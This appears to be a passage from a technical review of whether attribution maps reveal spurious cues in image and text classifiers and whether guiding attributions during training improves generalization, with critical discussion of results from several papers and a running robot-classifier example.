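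Hasić and colleagues planted two cues in a digit classifier: a small corner marker that indicated the digit 0, and a line of text that revealed the class. In chest X-rays, they planted a hospital marker that indicated an abnormal result. The table shows the percentage of inputs flagged at three thresholds. Inputs flagged in the rows without a cue are false alarms.

| Inputs | Threshold 0.05 | Threshold 0.10 | Threshold 0.20 |
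|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, no cue | 0% | 0% | 4.4% |
| Digits, image cue | 86.1% | 100% | 100% |
| Digits, text cue | 61.9% | 73.8% | 81.0% |
| X-rays, no cue | 0% | 0% | 6.7% |
| X-rays, image cue | 93.3% | 100% | 100% |

The test groups behind these rates had at most 15 digit inputs or 10 X-rays each, although the rates average three runs. Even with no false alarms among 10 X-rays, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 26% (a one-sided 95% limit). The thresholds do not guarantee any particular false-alarm rate, because Hasić and colleagues used the same reference inputs to define what is typical and to calibrate the ranks. They kept only test cases in which the cue contradicted the other evidence and the classifier followed the cue, so the detection rates apply only to clear-cut errors.

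The cues also had to be rare. They appeared in 2% of the digit data and 6% of the X-rays, and the reference populations included only four examples of each. If the classifier had relied on the same cue for at least 25 of the 200 reference digits, a new input with that cue could have had 25 similar neighbours and looked typical. The method would probably miss a cue that appears in every picture of a class, like the hospital tag in Adebayo and colleagues' experiments. Hasić and colleagues acknowledge that common shortcuts can go undetected and that legitimate inputs can look unusual.

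In one experiment, they applied the method to a commercial model that answered questions about 47 skin disease cases. The text's share of the attribution averaged 29.8% for the cases with the shortest descriptions and 52.7% for those with the longest. A hospital that writes longer reports could therefore shift the attribution without any spurious cue.

InterSHAP, an earlier method that also separates image, text and joint effects, performed about as well at detection without the generated edits. Its AUC was 0.985 for digits and 1.000 for X-rays, compared with 0.987 and 1.000 for the new method. The edits are more useful for finding the cue within a flagged input. In one case, removing the corner marker changed the answer from 0 to the correct digit, 7.

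### From a changed attribution to a spurious cue

Suppose the engineer finds that weight receives more attribution on new objects and concludes that weight was a spurious cue. This conclusion requires four premises:

1. **Change:** The difference is larger than the ordinary variation in attributions, with the same classifier and reference.
2. **Use:** The attribution reflects how the classifier uses weight, and not merely that weight stands out in the new data.
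3. **Learning:** The classifier uses weight because weight predicted the labels in training.
4. **Failure:** Weight does not predict the labels in the same way for the new objects.

The planted-cue experiments bear on these premises as follows.

| Premise | Support | Problems |
|---|---|---|
| Change | The watermark's effect on attributions was consistent over many pictures and networks | The SSIM comparisons of 2020 and 2022 had no baseline from retrained clean networks |
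| Use | Maps marked planted backgrounds and tags, and removing flagged cues changed answers | Maps also marked tags that normal networks ignored, and missed blur that spurious networks used |
| Learning | Detectors could tell spurious networks from clean ones by their maps | Watermarks received the most attribution from networks that had never seen one |
| Failure | None from attributions, because the researchers built this into the data | Longer descriptions shifted attribution to the text without a planted cue |

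*Hide and Seek* (2026) planted a shortcut at four different rates and measured attributions to recognisable concepts in the pictures. As networks relied more on the shortcut, their accuracy on clean pictures fell, and so did the attributions to real concepts. The correlation between the two was 0.85 on one dataset and 0.82 on the other. This shows that some attributions can track reliance across a series of networks, but an engineer with only one classifier can't make that comparison.

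The premise about failure is the hardest to support with attributions, because attributions don't use the true labels. For example, an object's weight could receive more attribution on the line that sorts solid blocks, where weight is a good cue.

Unchanged attributions don't rule out a spurious cue. A classifier may rely on blur that the maps don't show, or on a cue so common that its effect looks typical. The cue may also be equally present in both datasets.

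### Changing the suspected feature

An intervention directly tests whether the classifier uses a cue. The engineer can fill a light jug with water to make it heavier and see whether the classifier's answer changes. Ideally, everything else stays the same, including the heat flow, so the water should be at the jug's temperature and the robot should touch a part of the jug where the water makes no difference. Adebayo and colleagues ran the same kind of test when they added a tag to an X-ray to confirm that a network relied on the tag.

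Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, studied classifiers that decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In the training data, the odds of a contradiction were 2.86 times as high when the word "never" appeared, but this correlation alone doesn't show that a classifier uses the word.

Their system asks a language model to suggest superficial patterns that might predict the labels, and expresses each as a rule that a computer can check. After confirming that a pattern is associated with a label, it rewrites texts to remove the pattern while preserving the relation between the sentences. The rule checks that the pattern is gone, and another language model checks that the relation is the same. The effect on the probability of the associated label $y$ is

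$$\Delta p = p(y \mid x_{\text{edited}}) - p(y \mid x).$$

A clearly negative average means the classifier relied on the pattern. The test confirmed 9 of 10 patterns for BERT but 6 for RoBERTa, a related model trained on the same task. BERT relied on some patterns associated with contradiction that RoBERTa did not use. In sentiment classification, the test confirmed none of the patterns, and training the classifier to ignore them did not help.

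Such edits can also be misleading. By default, the system removes several patterns together when they occur in the same text, so a pattern the classifier ignores could appear to have an effect that another pattern caused. Any rewriting may also change a text's style or length. A useful control would be to rewrite texts to a similar extent but leave the pattern in place.

Even a perfect intervention shows only that the classifier uses a feature, not that the feature is spurious. Warming a steel flask to fingertip temperature may change the answer to "plastic", but heat flow is still a good cue under normal conditions. An intervention also can't show whether the classifier learned the cue from its training data. Adding a watermark could change the answers of a network that had never seen one, so the engineer would also need to test a control network or check the training data.

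The engineer needs labeled cases in which the feature and the label disagree to find out whether the feature misleads the classifier. Ravuru and Srivastava include this check before they edit any texts. For "never", they would test whether the classifier labels non-contradictory sentence pairs containing the word as contradictions more often than it does pairs without the word. For the robot, such cases are light metal cans and full plastic jugs.

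## Training classifiers to rely on the right features

If a classifier fails on new objects because it relies on the wrong features, training it to rely on the right ones should make it more accurate on those objects. Several research groups have tried this by training classifiers so that the attributions fall on features an expert considers relevant. This also tests whether attributions indicate how well a classifier will generalize. If misplaced attributions show why a classifier fails in a new domain, correcting them should usually prevent some of the failures.

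The touch classifier is the best case for penalizing a feature. Its score is 2·heat + 3·weight, and on the seen objects heat and weight are both 1 for metal and both −1 for plastic. Only the sum of the two coefficients affects those objects' scores, so the engineer can penalize the square of weight's coefficient and get a formula such as 5·heat, which gives every seen object the same score as before. The new formula also classifies the light metal and heavy plastic objects correctly. A neural network has no single coefficient for a pixel, so most methods penalize an attribution instead.

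### Penalties and masks

For images, the expert's knowledge usually comes as a mask. Let $m_p$ be 1 for every pixel $p$ in the relevant region and 0 elsewhere, $L_{\text{clf}}$ the ordinary classification loss, and $\lambda$ the strength of the penalty. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, penalized gradients outside the mask:

$$L_{\text{RRR}} = L_{\text{clf}} + \lambda \sum_p \Big[(1-m_p)\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_p}\sum_k \log \hat p_k\Big]^2,$$

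where $\hat p_k$ is the predicted probability of class $k$. They found that such models generalized much better when test conditions differed from training. GradMask, a later method for two classes, uses the gap between the class scores $\hat y_0$ and $\hat y_1$:

$$L_{\text{GradMask}} = L_{\text{clf}} + \lambda\,\Big\lVert (1-m)\odot\frac{\partial\,|\hat y_0-\hat y_1|}{\partial x}\Big\rVert_2 .$$

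Both penalties act on gradients, which can be zero even where a feature matters. A network can therefore lower either penalty by responding less to small changes in the background while still depending on what the background is. With two classes, the first penalty is also zero for any input to which the network gives both classes a probability of ½, because its inner derivative equals $(1-2\hat p_1)$ times the gradient of the log odds.

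ActDiff, short for activation difference, avoids gradients. It makes a copy of each training image in which the pixels outside the mask are in random order, and penalizes the difference between the network's internal activations $h$ for the two versions:

$$L_{\text{ActDiff}} = L_{\text{clf}} + \lambda\,\lVert h(x) - h(x_{\text{masked}})\rVert_2 .$$

In *Explainable Deep Classification Models for Domain Generalization*, Zunino, Bargal and colleagues set some of the network's activations to zero during training instead of adding a term to the loss. In every fifth pass through the training data, they compute a Grad-CAM map for the correct class of each image. If the map's brightest point lies on the object, they zero the activations wherever the map is zero. Otherwise, they zero the activations everywhere outside the object's true mask. The network then classifies the image from the remaining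 activations.

### Crosses, boxes and chest X-rays

The most thorough test of the link between attribution and generalization comes from Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019), in *Saliency Is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*. They started from the common assumption that good attribution maps go with good generalization. They compared ordinary training with five other methods: ActDiff, GradMask, the penalty of Ross and colleagues, "Masked" and "Adversarial". "Masked" trains the network on masked images and tests it on complete ones. "Adversarial" trains a second network to distinguish the classifier's activations for masked images from those for complete images, while the classifier learns to prevent this. They trained ten networks with each method.

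Their first dataset consisted of simple drawings with one or two crosses, which the network was trained to count. Every training image also had a small box in a bottom corner, on the left with one cross and on the right with two. In the validation and test images, the corners were reversed. The ordinary network had learned where the box was and nothing useful about the crosses, so it ranked every image in the wrong order and its AUC fell to 0.

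On these drawings, ActDiff, Adversarial, GradMask and the penalty of Ross and colleagues all moved the attribution away from the box. Networks whose maps overlapped more with the crosses tended to generalize better, as measured by AUC. However, the two gradient penalties made training unstable and never reached the best results.

The Masked networks were the exception, because they generalized well even though their maps still highlighted the box. They had never seen an intact box in training, so they can't have learned which class it indicates. But filters that detect the lines of a cross may also respond to the edges of a box, and that response can be large without favouring the wrong class. The watermark experiment had a similar result.

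The next two datasets used real X-rays. In the first, networks had to recognise an enlarged heart in X-rays from two collections, PadChest and one from the US National Institutes of Health. In training, 90% of the patients with the condition came from PadChest, but in the test set only 10% did. The mask was a circle that excluded the edges of the picture, because earlier networks had often highlighted the shoulder. In the second, networks had to recognise pneumonia, and the confounder was whether the X-rays had passed through the patient from front to back or from back to front. One view accounted for 90% of the pneumonia cases in training, and the other view accounted for 90% in the test set. The masks were boxes that experts had drawn around the signs of pneumonia.

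The table shows each method's AUC on the reversed test data, along with the overlap (intersection over union) between the mask and the brightest pixels of the integrated gradients map.

| Training method | Site, AUC | Site, overlap | View, AUC | View, overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Masked | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.08 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.02 |
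| Adversarial | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.62 | 0.05 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.08 |
| Ross and colleagues' penalty | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.05 |

For pneumonia, ActDiff gave the best AUC and the worst overlap. GradMask's overlap was as high as any, and clearly the highest when measured with plain gradients (0.17, compared with 0.10 for ordinary training), but its networks did no better than guessing. For enlarged hearts, ActDiff and GradMask greatly improved the overlap but raised the AUC by only 0.03 and 0.04, less than the standard deviation between ordinary networks. The Masked networks gained most in AUC, although their overlap was slightly worse than that of ordinary networks when measured with plain gradients or occlusion.

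Across the six rows, the correlation between AUC and overlap is about 0.5 for site and −0.1 for view. Six points are too few for either figure to mean much, but Viviano and colleagues also plotted every network and found no positive relation on the X-rays, though there was one on the drawings.

The overlaps for pneumonia are so low that we may learn little from them about any of the methods. Each map marks as many pixels as the mask contains, so if the mask covers a share $q$ of the picture, marking pixels at random gives an overlap of about $q/(2-q)$. For boxes that fill a tenth of the picture, that is 0.05, the same as for the ordinary networks. If none of the maps located the pneumonia much better than chance, their overlaps could hardly have tracked generalization. A relation between overlap and generalization would be easier to detect in the heart task, and there the evidence against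 one is weaker.

Overlap can also be low when the model has really improved. ActDiff limits the total effect of the background on the activations, but the maps show the size of each pixel's effect without its sign, so background pixels whose effects cancel out would still look bright. The confounder may also have been inside the mask. The direction of the X-rays changes the appearance of the whole chest, including the lungs, so a network can recognise the view from pixels there. Viviano and colleagues acknowledge that their methods cannot remove such cues.

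Without the confounder, correcting the attributions had no clear benefit. GradMask raised the overlap on the heart task from 0.42 to 0.48, but the AUC only from 0.93 to 0.94. ActDiff lowered the AUC from 0.93 to 0.63 on the heart task and from 0.76 to 0.60 on the pneumonia task. When the researchers allowed extremely weak penalties, ActDiff regained an AUC of 0.93 on the heart task but did not regain the accuracy it had lost on the pneumonia task.

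They had also tuned the penalties on validation data in which the confounder was already reversed. In another test, they used validation data with the same skew as the training data and fixed the penalty strength at 1. ActDiff's AUC for pneumonia was then 0.83 on the validation data but 0.33 on the test data, where ordinary networks scored 0.37. An engineer who wants to use such a penalty therefore needs some labeled examples from different conditions to set its strength, and could also use them to test the classifier directly.

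### Birds on the wrong background

Chang, Adam and Goldenberg, in *Towards Robust Classification Model by Counterfactual and Invariant Data Generation*, reached a similar result with photographs. Their main proposal was to add altered pictures to the training data. In some, they replaced the object with a plausible background and taught the network that the picture no longer showed the object's class. In others, they kept the object but replaced the background with noise or shuffled pixels. For comparison, they also used a gradient penalty,

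$$\lambda\;\frac{\sum_p (1-m_p)\,(\partial \hat y_c/\partial x_p)^2}{\sum_p (1-m_p)},$$

where $\hat y_c$ is the score of the correct class.

One of their tests used Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto pictures of land or water. In training, 95% of the birds had the matching background. The table shows results for test pictures in which none did. The attribution score measures how well a SHAP-based map picks out the bird's pixels, and a perfect map would score 100.

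| Training method | Attribution score | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 48.8 | 76.1% |
| Moderate gradient penalty | 55.0 | 77.6% |
| Strong gradient penalty | 57.7 | 72.4% |
| Pictures with random backgrounds added | 50.6 | 80.7% |
| Pictures without the bird added | 48.4 | 85.6% |
| Both kinds of pictures and a moderate penalty | 50.2 | 90.6% |

The strong penalty produced the best maps and the worst accuracy, while the largest improvements in accuracy hardly changed the maps.

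A direct test of reliance on the background, using the swapped-background images of ImageNet-9, suggests why. Chang and colleagues placed each object on a background from another class and measured how much the probability of the background's class rose. It rose by 10.1 percentage points in ordinary networks, 9.9 in networks with the penalty and 7.4 in networks trained with object-free pictures. The last two groups had almost the same attribution score on these images (58.8 and 58.7), so the maps did not show the difference in reliance that replacing the background revealed.

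The penalty did better on photographs from wildlife cameras, where it raised the AUC at unseen locations from 70.2% to 72.2%. Adding pictures with shuffled backgrounds improved the attribution score more (from 7.2 to 9.3, compared with 7.5 for the penalty) but raised the AUC only to 70.8%. Across all the trained networks, differences in attribution score accounted for 40% of the variation in accuracy on ImageNet-9 with wrong backgrounds, 8% on Waterbirds with wrong backgrounds and 16% at new camera locations. The relation was weaker or absent when backgrounds matched the labels, as expected, because ignoring the background doesn't help there.

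### From photographs to sketches

Zunino and colleagues trained networks on about 25,000 photographs of ten kinds of object and tested them on six unseen styles: computer graphics, clip art, infographics, paintings, quick drawings and sketches. Their feedback raised accuracy in every style, by a relative 2.56% on average. Since the average accuracy was about 51%, this is probably little more than one percentage point. Accuracy on new photographs was nearly the same with feedback (62.04%) as without it (61.87%).

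They also showed that the maps had improved. On validation photographs, the brightest point fell on the object in more of the correctly classified pictures, and the feedback gave better maps for 1,321 of them. Crowd workers compared the two maps for these pictures and preferred the new one in 67% of cases. But they judged only pictures on which the automatic measure already favoured the new network, so their preference is little evidence about the other pictures.

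These results don't show that better maps caused the gain. Zunino and colleagues measured the maps on photographs and the gain on other styles, so readers can't check whether the styles with the largest gains also had the largest changes in attribution. The feedback also regularly hides background activations, which trains the network to classify objects without their surroundings. Hiding the background at random intervals, without using any map, might have worked as well.

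### Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training

Two methods from 2026 report larger gains. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models*, combine guidance for the attributions with adversarial training, which makes a network resist tiny harmful changes to its input. Their method, EGAT, adds three terms to the ordinary loss:

$$L = L_{\text{clf}} + \lambda_1 L_{\text{adv}} + \lambda_2 L_{\text{guide}} + \lambda_3 L_{\text{reg}}.$$

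The first loss term, $L_{\text{adv}}$, penalizes changes in the prediction and in the Grad-CAM map when an attack alters the image. The second, $L_{\text{guide}}$, penalizes differences between the map and a guide that marks where the attribution should be. The third, $L_{\text{reg}}$, trains the network on blends of two images from the same class and favours maps with few bright areas.

The guide is just a greyscale copy of the photograph. Chen and colleagues reason that this brings out contrast and the edges of objects. But its values are also high wherever the photograph is bright, so for a black dog in snow it would direct the attribution to the snow.

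EGAT was tested on VLCS, which contains photographs of five kinds of object from four collections. Training on one collection and testing on each of the other three gives twelve combinations. EGAT was more accurate than ordinary training in eleven of them, and its average accuracy was 65.9%, compared with 61.5%. A simpler method, which shrinks all gradients without telling the network where to look, averaged 63.6%, nearly half of EGAT's improvement over ordinary training.

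Removing the guide and testing on unseen collections would show what the guide contributes. Chen and colleagues removed it but reported results only for new pictures from the training collection. They came closer to an answer by varying the guide's quality. The table shows accuracy in percent for networks trained on Caltech101 and tested on the other collections.

| Training method | LabelMe | SUN09 | VOC2007 |
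|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 28.1 | 34.7 | 48.0 |
| EGAT, greyscale guide with heavy noise | 36.9 | 37.4 | 41.0 |
| EGAT, greyscale guide | 38.2 | 39.0 | 46.6 |
| EGAT, human-labelled guide | 40.2 | 45.4 | 56.8 |

The last three rows differ only in the guide, so they are good evidence that guidance affects accuracy in unseen domains. They are weaker evidence about the attributions, because Chen and colleagues showed maps for three pictures from the unseen collections but did not measure whether the maps for those collections moved onto the objects. Within the training collections, they measured comprehensiveness and sufficiency, and on SUN09 the EGAT network was worse than the ordinary one by both measures. Yet after training on SUN09, EGAT raised average accuracy on the other three collections from 64.7% to 69.4%.

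*From Attribution to Action* (2025) also tests its method on VLCS, but uses a learned mask instead of a fixed guide. It reports 96.6% accuracy on Caltech101 after training on LabelMe, compared with 91.9% for the strongest alternative. The paper attributes the gain to the alignment between the attributions and the learned mask, but a comparison of whole methods can't show that this alignment is the cause.

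### Keeping two maps apart

An engineer who knows the confounder but has no masks could use eX2L, which Medina, Miñoza and Ibañez (2026), in *eXplaining to Learn (eX2L)*, propose. The method trains two networks at once. One predicts the class $y$, such as a dog's breed, and the other predicts the confounder $c$, such as the type of background. The loss penalizes similarity between their Grad-CAM maps $M^y$ and $M^c$:

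$$L = L_{\text{clf}}(x,y) + \lambda_c L_{\text{clf}}(x,c) + \lambda_{\text{sim}}\,S(M^y, M^c).$$

The penalty is meant to make the breed network use the dog when the background network uses the background. But the penalty trains both networks, so the background network could change instead. It might identify a beach from the sand while the breed network continues to use the sea.

Medina and colleagues tested eX2L on Spawrious, a set of generated dog pictures in which each breed's backgrounds differ between training and testing. The table gives average accuracy and accuracy on the worst combination of breed and background, both in percent and averaged over three runs. GroupDRO is an older method that trains on whichever combination has the highest loss and uses no maps.

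| Method | Easy task, average | Easy task, worst | Hard task, average | Hard task, worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.0 | 84.1 | 77.4 | 54.9 |
| GroupDRO | 95.1 | 90.3 | 77.7 | 54.4 |
| eX2L | 94.3 | 88.1 | 82.2 | 66.3 |

The gain on the hard task is large but uncertain, since eX2L's worst-group accuracy had a standard deviation of 8.7 points between runs. These figures also come from the best of five measures of similarity between maps. Another measure did almost as well, at 64.3%, but the other three scored 54.1%, 46.1% and 38.0%. If keeping the maps apart is what helps, those three must have failed to keep them apart or disrupted training in some other way. Medina and colleagues include heatmaps as illustrations but did not measure how much the maps overlapped after training, so their results don't show whether keeping the maps apart is what helps.

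The comparison with ordinary training also doesn't separate the effect of the penalty from that of balanced sampling. eX2L was trained on every available combination of breed and background equally often, while ordinary training drew pictures at random, and no run used balanced sampling without the penalty. In a preliminary comparison on Waterbirds, switching from random to balanced sampling raised the worst-group accuracy of one version of eX2L from 18% to 86%.

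GroupDRO also used balanced sampling but gained nothing on the hard Spawrious task, which suggests that sampling alone does not explain eX2L's result there. With a larger network, however, worst-group accuracy was 34.4% for ordinary training, 47.7% for GroupDRO and 50.4% for eX2L, so GroupDRO achieved most of eX2L's improvement without using attribution maps.

### Separating the maps from the masks

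Attribution maps can change a great deal with little effect on accuracy. *CAMAL* (Hundal, Dong and colleagues, 2026) adds a loss term equal to the average Grad-CAM value outside the object minus the average inside it. On new pictures from three datasets, the resulting maps overlapped the object masks by 34% to 81%, compared with 2% to 13% for maps trained on approximate regions from another model. Accuracy was similar or somewhat better. The training and test pictures came from the same datasets, so a background cue would usually have worked in both, and the results don't show whether the new maps would help in another domain.

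A mask also shows the network where the object is, and an engineer can use that information without constraining the attributions. In *Where Not to Learn*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) therefore included control networks that learned from the same masks in other ways, for example from pictures with swapped backgrounds. They also checked the attribution maps with methods not used in training, because a network can learn to satisfy one method without changing what it relies on. Their method penalizes the most influential region only if it lies outside the mask, and limits how much additional regions outside it can add. It improved accuracy and agreement with the masks, but they caution that such agreement does not establish what a network relies on.

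### When the useful features change

Even correct guidance can do harm if the features that identify a class differ between domains. The theoretical argument for EGAT assumes that the label depends only on the object, and that only the background changes between domains. The EGAT paper points out that when this is false, training a network to keep its attributions stable can make it rely on features that do not carry over to the new domain.

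The robot that unloads a dishwasher has this problem. Everything it touches is about as warm as its fingertip, so suppose that every object has a heat value of −1, while the metal cutlery is still heavy (1) and the plastic cups light (−1). The corrected classifier, with a score of 5·heat, gives every object −5 and calls all the cutlery plastic. The original classifier gets everything right because it also uses weight, which the engineer trained the corrected classifier to ignore. It gives the cutlery −2 + 3 = 1 and the cups −2 − 3 = −5.

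The attributions would not reveal the mistake, because with the training objects as the reference, heat receives all of the attribution both in the kitchen and at the dishwasher. The EGAT paper suggests weakening the guidance during training when the network is uncertain about altered pictures. Uncertainty would not reveal this mistake either, because the steel fork's score of −5 corresponds to a probability of more than 99% that it is plastic.
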